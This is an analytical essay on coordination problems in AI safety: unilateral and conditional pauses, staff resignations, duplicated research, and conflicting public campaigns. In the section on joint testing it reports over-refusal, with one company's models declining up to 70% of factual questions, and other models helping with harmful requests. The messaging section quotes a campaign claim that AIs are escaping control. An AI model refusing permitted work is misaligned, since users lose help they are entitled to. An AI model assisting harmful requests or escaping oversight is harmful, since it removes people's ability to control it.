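The length of the lead is easier to judge. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is in effect following something like Plan C, but will probably have less than a month of lead left to use for safety. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). If both are right, a late pause by Anthropic alone would provide only a small fraction of the time needed.

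A short lead also weakens Alexander's argument because a company less than a month ahead has little lead to lose by stopping. It would still lose its influence and income, and the industry would have one fewer careful competitor. But Plan C depends on having spare time at the critical moment, and a short lead can't provide it.

### Pausing on conditions

Irving argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause, in which a company stops forever and dismisses its researchers. In the version Irving defends, one frontier developer announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its smaller experiments aimed at new capabilities. Its staff move to safety research and to improving existing products. If others do not follow, the company resumes training.

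The company can also decide for itself which of its teams and projects the pause covers. This is much simpler than negotiating a definition that suits every developer. It can later adapt the definition with other companies and countries as they join.

A conditional pause limits the loss that worries Alexander. A company with a six-month lead that pauses for two months and then resumes loses at most two months of that lead, and gives its rivals a chance to show whether they will follow. But if the company is less than a month ahead, even a two-month pause would probably let a rival overtake it.

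Irving argues that getting a company to promise a pause under certain conditions is no easier than getting it to stop outright, because such a promise requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies seldom do. If a rival postpones a large training run by six weeks, it may be joining the pause, repairing a fault or waiting for new chips. If it halts its largest runs but continues small experiments, the two companies may disagree about whether it has paused, since each can interpret the evidence in its own favor.

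Irving's own proposal postpones the problem but does not remove it. The company stops first and has to judge whether enough others have joined only when it considers starting again, by which time it can observe more of its rivals' behaviour. Setting a date for that decision in advance would make it harder for the company to drift back into the race.

Lifland favours a similar sequence for the United States. The country would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

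Amodei wants to slow frontier AI development without halting it. In a passage Lifland quotes, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he believes it can be built safely. He writes that his company would stop if it ever came to believe that it couldn't be. That promise, too, depends on ambiguous evidence, because there is no agreed test that would show the company had been wrong.

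### Leaving the company

Employees face the same choice on a smaller scale, and several made it publicly in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before the September calls for restraint. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

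On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, turned these individual decisions into general advice in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Others with serious fears have stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI act as its developers intend), personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. A person in that position can delay a release or insist on a test. Employees who leave lose that power, but they can speak more freely and no longer add to the company's good reputation.

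The effect of a resignation depends heavily on who else resigns. One safety researcher out of fifty is probably easy to replace. If the twenty most worried researchers leave, the remaining thirty are on average less worried than the original team, and the next internal vote on a release will look more reassuring than it should. Bengio's advice could therefore make a company less cautious if it keeps going, but a group of resignations could also do more than a single one to make it stop. Mowshowitz thinks people who quit major laboratories and raise the alarm obviously achieve something, and the calls for restraint in September fit his view.

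### Which of these choices can one actor make for everyone?

Deploying a dangerous AI is a unilateralist situation in the full sense, just like the release of sulphates by one of the twenty countries.

Stopping alone is different because the others remain free to continue. It may be a mistake, but even a company far in the lead can only hold back the frontier until someone catches up. The fact that no rival has stopped is weak evidence against stopping, since rivals have commercial reasons to continue. An employee who resigns also leaves others free to continue, but a resignation that reveals dangerous secrets could affect everyone.

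A joint pause among developers is a spoiler case because any one of them can ruin it. If each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all five keep it is only 59%. Alexander's second choice, a late pause among careful companies, would face this problem when the rewards for breaking the pause were greatest.

A developer may race to forestall a rival because it misjudges its own carefulness, wants the prize, or does not know that the rival would have agreed to wait. These causes can combine, and neither conformity nor a payment can be relied on to work against all three.

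Sound plans can also fail because different people follow different ones. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this coordination problem with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Suppose two careful AI companies are in a similar position. They have a 40% chance of avoiding disaster if both continue and later pause together, and the same chance if both stop now and press governments for a general pause. If one stops and the other continues, the chance falls to 15%, because the company that continues has no partner for the later pause, and its progress undermines the other's appeal for an early one.

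Suppose one company thinks stopping is slightly better, and the other slightly prefers to continue. Each follows its own judgement, and together they get the worst result. To avoid this, each needs to know what the other will do. Neither is reckless, and greater caution would not help either of them decide which plan to choose.

Mowshowitz argues that many efforts can serve both plans. Safety research is useful before and during a pause, and better ways to check what rivals are doing would help with an early pause or a late one. The plans conflict most when one choice rules out the other, such as whether a company keeps its lead or gives it up, or whether a head of safety stays or leaves. Supporters of the two plans have the most to gain from talking to each other before they make those decisions.

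## How much effort is wasted when groups do not coordinate their work?

Most duplicated effort comes from ignorance of what others are doing, but two groups doing the same work are not always wasting it.

Repeating work is wasteful when it neither increases confidence in the answer nor produces it sooner. Repeating a doubtful result is useful because a second laboratory may catch an error or show that the finding depends on one particular set-up. Gaps, meaning worthwhile work that nobody does, are probably a larger loss than wasteful repetition, and they are harder to notice because work that was never done leaves no publications.

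### Ten teams and ten approaches

Suppose ten teams each choose one of ten equally promising approaches at random. The chance that a given team passes over a given approach is 0.9, so the chance that all ten pass over it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. On average, the teams therefore cover about 6.5 approaches and leave 3.5 untouched. The chance that they cover all ten is about 1 in 2,800.

A shared list would solve the problem, since each team could pick an approach that nobody had taken. Without a list, it takes 29 teams on average to cover every approach.

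Real teams also favor popular approaches. In the last column of the table, each team has a 50% chance of choosing the most popular approach and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random.

| Teams | Approaches covered with a shared list | Covered by random choice | Covered when one approach is fashionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 8.8 | 7.1 |
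| 30 | 10 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

These figures count a second team on the same approach as worthless, which is often wrong.

### When a second team is worth more than a new approach

Suppose approach A has an 80% chance of being sound and approach B a 30% chance, and that a team working on a sound approach succeeds half the time. Two teams on A have a 60% chance of at least one success, compared with 49% for one team on each. The second team on A helps because the first could easily fail even if the approach is sound. If teams succeeded 95% of the time on a sound approach, splitting them would be better, with an 83% chance of at least one success compared with 80% for two teams on A.

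Doubling up therefore makes sense when the work is hard to carry out, and spreading out makes sense when the main doubt is which approach is right. Nelson (1959) studied the second situation in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, asking when the US Air Force should pay for competing projects with the same goal, and published a further analysis in 1961. The case for competing projects was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes at low cost compared with the whole system. RAND, which published the study, adds in its summary that the early stages of work must be capable of removing much of the uncertainty.

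For example, suppose that an aircraft programme will cost about $200 million, that a design's true cost is typically $20 million above or below that, and that building a prototype reveals its true cost. Building two prototypes and choosing the cheaper design saves about $11 million on average. A third prototype saves another $5.6 million and a fourth another $3.7 million. If each prototype costs $5 million, the Air Force should build three.

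Choosing the most attractive of several prototypes involves the same mathematics as the unilateralist's curse, where the outcome depends on the most extreme of several estimates. But the choice is safe with prototypes because groups can measure how well each one works instead of estimating it.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) found that supporting more approaches is worthwhile when the benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to succeed. For example, if a discovery is worth 100 and each attempt costs 5, the best number of attempts is three when each has a 60% chance of success and seven when each has a 20% chance.

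Without coordination, competitors may make far more attempts than that. If each successful team has an equal chance of getting the whole prize, joining is profitable until there are 19 teams. The last twelve raise the chance that at least one succeeds from 79% to 99%, which is worth about 20, but they cost 60. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* also concludes that uncertainty justifies some duplication and that competition can produce too much.

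### Can ambition divide the work?

Competition can also spread people across different theories. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between the old theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston and Lavoisier's new chemistry. In the morning the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all abandon phlogiston as soon as they hear the news, although the evidence has hardly changed. The community would do better to keep some people on each theory.

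Kitcher, a philosopher of science, argued that personal ambition could lead scientists to divide their work between competing theories. A chemist who wants credit for a discovery has a reason to work on the theory that fewer chemists are pursuing, even if it is less likely to be true.

Suppose ten chemists must choose between theory A, which has a 60% chance of being right, and theory B, which has a 30% chance. Each chemist working on the right theory has a 30% chance of proving it. If all ten choose A because it is more likely to be right, the chance of a proof is 58%. The best division, six on A and four on B, raises it to 76%. If each chemist instead chooses the theory that offers the best chance of personal credit, eight work on A and two on B, and the chance of a proof is 72%. Chemists seeking credit therefore achieve most of the improvement that a planner could.

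To divide their work among theories, scientists need to know roughly how many others are working on each one. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* describes how scientists divide the work without an explicit plan, by learning from one another and responding to grants, prizes and prestige. Companies that keep their research secret withhold much of the information this requires.

### Treatment trials during COVID-19

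The pandemic made uncoordinated research unusually easy to measure, because researchers have to register clinical trials publicly. In *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, Janiaud, Axfors and colleagues (2020) found 689 trials of treatments and preventive measures from the first 100 days. Half of them planned to recruit 120 people or fewer. The malaria drug hydroxychloroquine alone accounted for 110 trials. By early July only 35 trials of any kind had finished, and of the 112 that reported recruitment details, almost half had recruited less than a fifth of the people they needed.

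Trials of that size could seldom have shown whether a drug saved lives, which was the most important question. If 20% of untreated patients die and a drug prevents a quarter of those deaths, a trial needs 906 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, according to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*. The median planned group had 134.

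Sacks, North and colleagues, in *The Landscape of COVID-19 Research in the United States*, estimated how much dividing patients among many trials reduced the chance of detecting effective treatments. They examined 200 American trials, including four late-stage trials of drugs that prevent blood clots. A typical trial among those four had a 22% chance of detecting a drug that cut deaths by a fifth. A single trial with all 4,832 patients would have had an 86% chance. For the three most commonly tested types of treatment, pooling would have raised the chance from less than 25% to more than 98%. The comparison somewhat favors pooling, because it combines trials of different drugs of the same type and because many of the trials set out to measure symptoms, which required fewer patients.

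Many small trials can produce misleading results as well as inconclusive ones. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug will look beneficial in about one trial in 40. If twenty teams test it separately, the chance that at least one gets a false success is about 40%. If that team then promotes the drug, its error can affect everyone.

How much of this work was duplication depends heavily on the definition. *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* (Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues, 2022) examined 500 trials from the first half of 2020. It called a trial potentially redundant if an earlier one matched it in several respects, including the type of patient, the treatment, the comparison group and the main outcome. Only 4.1% met that definition, but 82% resembled an earlier trial when the study ignored the comparison group and the outcome. Some differed only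 in trivial ways, such as measuring the time until death instead of the death rate.

Hutchinson and colleagues judged that only 30% of the trials they could fully assess were likely to be informative. The most common fault was poor design, which affected 56% of the late-stage trials, usually because doctors or patients knew who was getting the drug. Coordination alone would not have fixed that, because a hospital can run a badly designed trial of a drug that nobody else is testing.

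The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was harsher. In September 2020, Janet Woodcock, who led the US government's work on COVID-19 treatments, estimated that about 6% of trial arms (groups of patients within trials) would produce usable data, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force ‘Soul Searching’ Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System*. She and her colleague Kevin Bugin published the FDA's assessment in 2021. In *Re-evaluating clinical trials to ensure their effective progress* (Woodcock, 2021), she blamed a lack of randomisation, small numbers and "great duplication of effort".

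The most serious loss was probably of patients who could have joined better trials. A workshop summary, the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2022), concludes that by the time larger and better trials started, the early ones had taken up most of the available patients and clinical staff. The poor trials therefore contributed to the shortage of good ones.

### One large trial

In March 2020 the Oxford scientists Martin Landray and Peter Horby designed RECOVERY, a single British trial that randomly assigned hospital patients with Covid-19 to one of several treatments or to ordinary care. All the treatments shared one comparison group, which reduced the number of patients needed. Five separate drug trials with 1,000 patients in each group would need 10,000 patients, but one trial with a shared comparison group would need 6,000. The organisers could also drop drugs that failed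 and add new ones.

The RECOVERY trial began recruiting on 19 March and eventually ran at 176 hospitals. By 8 June it had 11,303 patients (*Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*). Eight days later its investigators reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths, by about a third among patients on ventilators. The trial also found that hydroxychloroquine did not help, a question that more than a hundred smaller trials were designed to answer.

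Part of this success was due to Britain's health system. In *What can policymakers learn from the UK’s RECOVERY trial*, Sachs, Sherkow and colleagues (2021) credit a single national health service, shared medical records and a letter in which the country's five most senior doctors urged hospitals to take part. They also mention criticisms, including that the organisers did not explain clearly how they chose drugs and that they gave some drugs to more patients than necessary.

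The United States had a coordinated programme too, called ACTIV, but it was much slower. In *Transformation of the Clinical Trial Enterprise*, Stern and Trusheim (2024) compare the two programmes' aspirin trials. RECOVERY enrolled 7,351 patients in 140 days. ACTIV enrolled 164 in 273 days and stopped early because too few became seriously ill to give an answer. BioCentury's *Mastering master protocols* looked at 16 COVID-19 studies with a shared design and found that only RECOVERY and one other, REMAP-CAP, worked as well as people had hoped. A common plan evidently achieves little if hospitals can't easily join it.

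REMAP-CAP also illustrates the difference between useful and wasteful repetition. When RECOVERY found that steroids worked, REMAP-CAP stopped its own steroid test after 403 patients and turned to other questions. But both trials tested drugs that block an inflammatory signal called interleukin-6, and doctors had better reason to trust the result because both found a benefit.

### The cost of racing for credit

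Kitcher's ambitious chemists spread themselves across theories, but in his account they don't hurry. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured the effects of hurrying among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database includes objective measures of each structure's quality, which few other fields have.

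A scientist who works longer on a protein structure can improve it, but runs a greater risk that somebody else will publish first. Hill and Stein predicted that the most promising proteins would attract the most competitors and that scientists would rush them. They found that structures with more scientific potential did attract more competition, and that scientists finished them faster and less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which makes it less likely that the work was worse simply because promising proteins were harder to work on.

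Hill and Stein estimate that improving the poor structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the database began in 1971. Secrecy and rivalry can lead groups to duplicate work, and can also make that work bad enough that somebody has to redo it.

Scientists may also be rushing for a smaller reward than they think. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work, although it received less attention. A company that loses a race to build advanced AI could lose much more, so it might have an even stronger reason to rush.

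### What is known about AI safety research

People often assert that the field of AI safety duplicates a lot of its work. They may well be right, but nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement for the field. There is no public register of the safety experiments that companies run, and many unsuccessful ones probably stay private.

The best indirect evidence concerns benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *SafetyPrompts*, a review by Paul Röttger and colleagues (2024), found more than a hundred open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Developers used only a small fraction of them when releasing models, and different developers chose different ones. Very few datasets covered languages other than English. This looks like the crowding and gaps in the example of the ten teams. But two datasets on the same subject can test different things, and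 the review did not estimate how much work was redundant.

Surveys of the field have a similar limitation. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety. Sorting them by organisation and topic can show which areas are crowded or neglected, but not whether two people are running the same experiment.

Charitable funding for the field is concentrated. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, has long been the largest philanthropic funder. A dominant funder sees many proposals and can avoid paying for the same work twice, but its mistakes affect the whole field. If a single funder wrongly rejects 30% of good ideas, those ideas get no money. If three funders judge independently and each wrongly rejects 30%, fewer than 3% of good ideas go unfunded. This is the benefit of letting any one of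 several funders approve research that can do little harm.

In November 2024 an international network of government AI safety institutes ran its first joint testing exercise, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, on Meta's model Llama 3.1. One purpose was to learn how much small differences in method affected the results. Such replication is useful because institutes can't safely divide up the testing until they know they would get similar results. The network did not show how much work the exercise saved.

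In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards turned off, and published the results in August. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. The comparisons were not quite fair because each company knew its own models better.

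The exercise repeated some work on purpose because a company's tests may share its blind spots. If one set of tests misses a dangerous flaw 30% of the time, two independent sets both miss it 9% of the time. Two sets whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 both miss it about 20% of the time. A test by an outsider with different methods is therefore more useful than another test by the same team. But the exercise covered models already in use, so it could not prevent their release. It also provides no estimate of how much work the two companies normally duplicate.

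### Does cheap AI labour make duplication harmless?

If AI systems can run an experiment for a hundredth of what it used to cost, repeating one by accident wastes much less money. Letting two teams run the same experiment may be cheaper than holding a meeting to decide who should do it. Cheap labour could also leave fewer approaches untried, since a hundred random attempts at ten approaches would almost certainly cover them all.

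AI systems are unlikely to choose at random, though. Copies of one model, given the same literature, may well rank the same ideas highest. If they all work only on the same four of the ten approaches, the other six get no work, no matter how many copies there are. Too much communication can also make human teams' ideas more similar.

Some of the waste doesn't shrink as labour gets cheaper. In the pandemic, small trials were too easy to start, and patients were scarce. For AI safety, the scarce resources may be computing power, access to unreleased models and people who can judge whether a result is right. Anthropic found with Project Glasswing that it was easier to discover software flaws than to check and repair them. Suppose a hundred AI-run experiments produce results that each take an expert a day to check, and sixty repeat the other forty. Even if the experiments cost almost nothing,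 the repeats use up sixty days of the expert's time unless someone spots them first.

More experiments also produce more false successes. If AI systems test a worthless safety method a hundred times, and each test has a one in 40 chance of wrongly showing a benefit, the chance of at least one false success is 92%. Anyone who sees only the successful test will be misled. A shared record of all attempts, including failures, would therefore become more useful as experiments got cheaper, even if nobody used it to divide up the work.

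## Do mixed public messages weaken the case for AI safety?

Public warnings don't add to each other's credibility as easily as repeated experiments do, because a second group usually asks for something different from the first, and listeners may decide to ignore both.

### From one sentence to many demands

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Hoes and Gilardi, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The statement made no specific demand, so people who opposed a pause could sign it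 too.

Advocates later asked for more. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they called for an international halt. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that the actress Whoopi Goldberg, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio had praised the book. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

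In January 2026, Amodei warned in an essay that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September, he and the heads of rival companies called for a slowdown, while President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that, according to Reason magazine, would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The campaign group ControlAI also wants a prohibition (*Superintelligent AI*).

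MIRI began an advertising campaign in November, with a cinema film and outdoor advertisements in New York. Its website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions of an online service. The first term is "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control." In another, MIRI accuses the companies of breaking their safety promises, citing Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause development that it couldn't make safe as one example. Someone who heard Amodei ask for a slowdown in September could therefore read in November, from people who also fear AI, that his company doesn't keep its word.

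### Four ways to get in each other's way

Contradictory demands can split support. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators want a stronger law on AI. Of these, 25 want a ban, 20 want pacing and 15 want only outside inspections. If each votes only for their favourite bill, all three bills fail, although 60 legislators would prefer any of them to no law. A single agreed demand would avoid this, but any one group can prevent a united front by refusing to support it, which makes this a spoiler case.

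Campaigns can also compete for attention. Newspapers have limited space and officials have limited time, so each new warning may leave less of both for the others. This problem is closer to overcrowding than to the unilateralist's curse, because no single group decides how much attention the rest will get.

If the public treats everyone who worries about AI as one camp, one group's mistake embarrasses all of them, which makes this a unilateralist situation. If each of 20 groups has an independent 5% chance of making a prominent false prediction in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. That group will probably be the one most confident in an alarming forecast. For example, sceptics can still cite the fears about GPT-2 against people who had nothing to do with those fears.

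The first account people hear of a new danger may shape how they interpret later ones, and whoever speaks first chooses that account for everybody. Suppose ten groups each want to launch a campaign at the best possible moment, and their estimates of that moment are typically off by six months in either direction. On average, the first group will launch about nine months too soon. If the badly timed campaign leaves people bored or suspicious, the other nine groups will have to campaign to that same public.

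### The accusation of hype

AI companies' warnings show how one speaker's motives can discredit other speakers. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of the suspicion that the warnings are a trick. One is that they are advertising, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. Another is that they distract newspapers from more immediate problems, such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular is that they are an attempt at regulatory capture, the charge David Sacks made against Amodei's plan. Quartz made a milder version of the point, observing that Amodei's January essay also reads as "a positioning statement".

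Alexander considers all three stories clearly false. He first points to experts with nothing to sell. A 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Of the three scientists often called the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the danger, and Bengio, who had no major AI company behind him, also took up activism. The third, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

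Alexander also shows that some company leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said publicly that he hoped competing developers could be made to cooperate on safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories that might eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

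Alexander's history is good evidence that the companies did not invent the danger to sell their products, but weaker evidence that the laws they propose are not self-serving. Someone who has feared AI since 2013 can still prefer regulation that suits his company, perhaps without noticing, so a person could accept all of that history and still share Sacks's worry.

The former employees on Alexander's list are also a selected group. They resigned because they were alarmed, so we can infer little from them about what the colleagues who stayed think. But some of them risked their own money to voice their opinions. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares.

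The accusation that the warnings are a joint plot would be much harder to answer if only companies gave them. Academics, former employees and campaigners who criticise the companies make a plot less plausible because the companies did not approve their criticism. MIRI's attack on Anthropic for breaking a promise may hurt Amodei's credibility, but it may also make the warning he and MIRI share more believable.

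### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday when AI was already doing harm. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their editorial and a similarly dismissive *Washington Post* article. If the editors were right, campaigns about extinction risk would draw attention away from problems such as biased decisions, fake pornography and misinformation.

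Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in total. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about catastrophe differed from the control group's.

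| Rating | Scale | First measured | Repeated with 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm in both experiments. The −0.42 is the only sign of distraction in the table, and it did not recur in the larger experiment. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 predictions registered in advance, so chance alone would produce three or four apparently significant results even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the −0.42 was borderline significant, while both results in the first row and the +0.18 in the second row remained clearly significant.

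That +0.18 gives a little support to the claim in the essay *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* that one fear about AI usually strengthens another. The effect appeared again in the larger experiment but was too weak to rule out chance. In every condition, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The experiments are strong evidence about what readers feel just after seeing a few headlines, but they can't show how institutions divide their money. A person can rate both dangers highly, while a ministry with funds for one new programme has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that the results count against the idea that individuals get distracted, but leaves open the effects on funding, regulators' attention and which experts are heard.

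Proving distraction at that level would also require showing what caused it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, which then drew attention away from present harms. It suggests that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear.

### Do radicals hurt moderates?

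In research on social movements, the radical flank effect is the influence of extreme groups on support for moderate ones. It could be positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the public blames them for what the extremists do.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants first read about a group whose aims and tactics varied between participants. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

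Radical tactics by one group increased support for the moderate group. In the climate experiment, the moderates' average support was 73 points when the other group had been violent or destructive and 69 when it had been peaceful. The effect was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, and about the same size in the animal rights experiment. Participants seemed to find the moderates less extreme by contrast and to identify with them more.

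Radical aims made the group that held them much less popular but did not measurably change support for the moderates in either experiment. This matters for AI because campaigners in the field differ mostly in their aims. MIRI and Anthropic, for example, want very different things, but neither uses violence. If the result carries over, MIRI's demand for a halt will not do much to help or harm the case for pacing.

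Simpson and colleagues warn that their method makes a positive effect more likely to appear. Reading about two groups in quick succession makes the contrast obvious, but in ordinary life people may remember only that some climate group did something outrageous.

*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) studied a real campaign. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, which ran the study, surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the protests, according to its early report. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

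Most of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth probably had causes other than greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. Awareness rose by an average of 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, a third of the average 0.06-point increase in support. A United Nations climate conference took place at the same time and may explain much of the rest.

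Other studies are less favourable to radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment with 8,001 French people, who read about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax. Moderate groups gained nothing. But Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which extreme protests turned people against the activists without reducing support for climate action.

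The audience's politics may explain some of the conflict. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. After a month with more coverage of Last Generation, a group that blocked traffic, comments about the moderate group Fridays for Future became more favourable in left-leaning outlets and less favourable in right-leaning ones. These patterns disappeared over longer periods.

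Together, the studies suggest that extreme groups mainly make themselves less popular, and that their effect on moderates is small and can be positive or negative. The risk of guilt by association may be greater in AI campaigns than in climate campaigns. Social Change Lab thought the positive effect might work best in large movements, where the public can easily tell radicals from moderates, but most people have probably never heard of MIRI or learned how its position differs from Anthropic's.

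### Who controls the first impression?

Opponents can link people to a radical group even when those people reject it. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) describes how a Conservative minister called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", although Labour's leaders had called the group pathetic. Labour's similar policy on new oil and gas licences was enough for the attack. A politician who wants to portray pacing as the first step towards a ban could attack Anthropic in a similar way.

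A group can also lose control of its own message. In a sample of 250 people that was not nationally representative, Berglund and colleagues found that 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only about 7% could say with reasonable accuracy that it wanted to stop new fossil fuel projects. Newspaper coverage may partly explain the confusion. In April 2022, soon after the protests began, 19 of the 27 *Guardian* articles that mentioned the group stated its demand clearly. In June 2023, only 2 of 34 did. By then reporters were writing about arrests, disruption and political arguments over the group.

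The damage to the issue itself seems to have been temporary. During the summer of 2023, British opinion turned against a ban on new oil and gas licences, but by February 2025 supporters again outnumbered opponents, roughly as before. Berglund and colleagues attribute the shift mostly to the government's arguments about energy security, and found no lasting fall in concern about climate change. The protesters' bad reputation lasted longer, and the government used it to justify harsher laws against protest.

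These cases suggest that early framing can shape people's views of a group more firmly than their views of its cause. This is somewhat reassuring for people who fear that one clumsy campaign could permanently discredit the subject of AI risk. The comparison is imperfect, because the British public had known about climate change for decades, whereas many people are only now forming their first opinion about superintelligence.

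Caleb Biddulph, a LessWrong user who defended MIRI's film, noted that people already know the idea of AI killing humans from *The Terminator* and similar stories. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, replied that people who know AI through bad customer service chatbots will find the connection to those stories far-fetched. The same post warned that viewers may confuse "superintelligence" with "Super Intelligence", Trump's new name for AI. If so, a campaign could spend money persuading people to oppose something they have misunderstood.

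### What should a listener make of expert disagreement?

There is much less direct evidence on how the public reacts when worried experts contradict one another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a study of whether AI experts respond differently to different arguments. Some read a leading researcher's summary of the danger, others a vivid story about the near future, and others a news article that left extinction out. The study is useful to anyone who wants to persuade experts, but it doesn't show how the public reacts to their disagreement.

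How much expert disagreement should matter depends on what the experts disagree about. Suppose a safety law would cost $1 billion and halve the risk of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The law is worth having if the risk is above 2%. Three experts who put the risk at 5%, 20% and 80% should therefore all support it. A legislator would be wrong to reject the law because the experts could not agree on a number.

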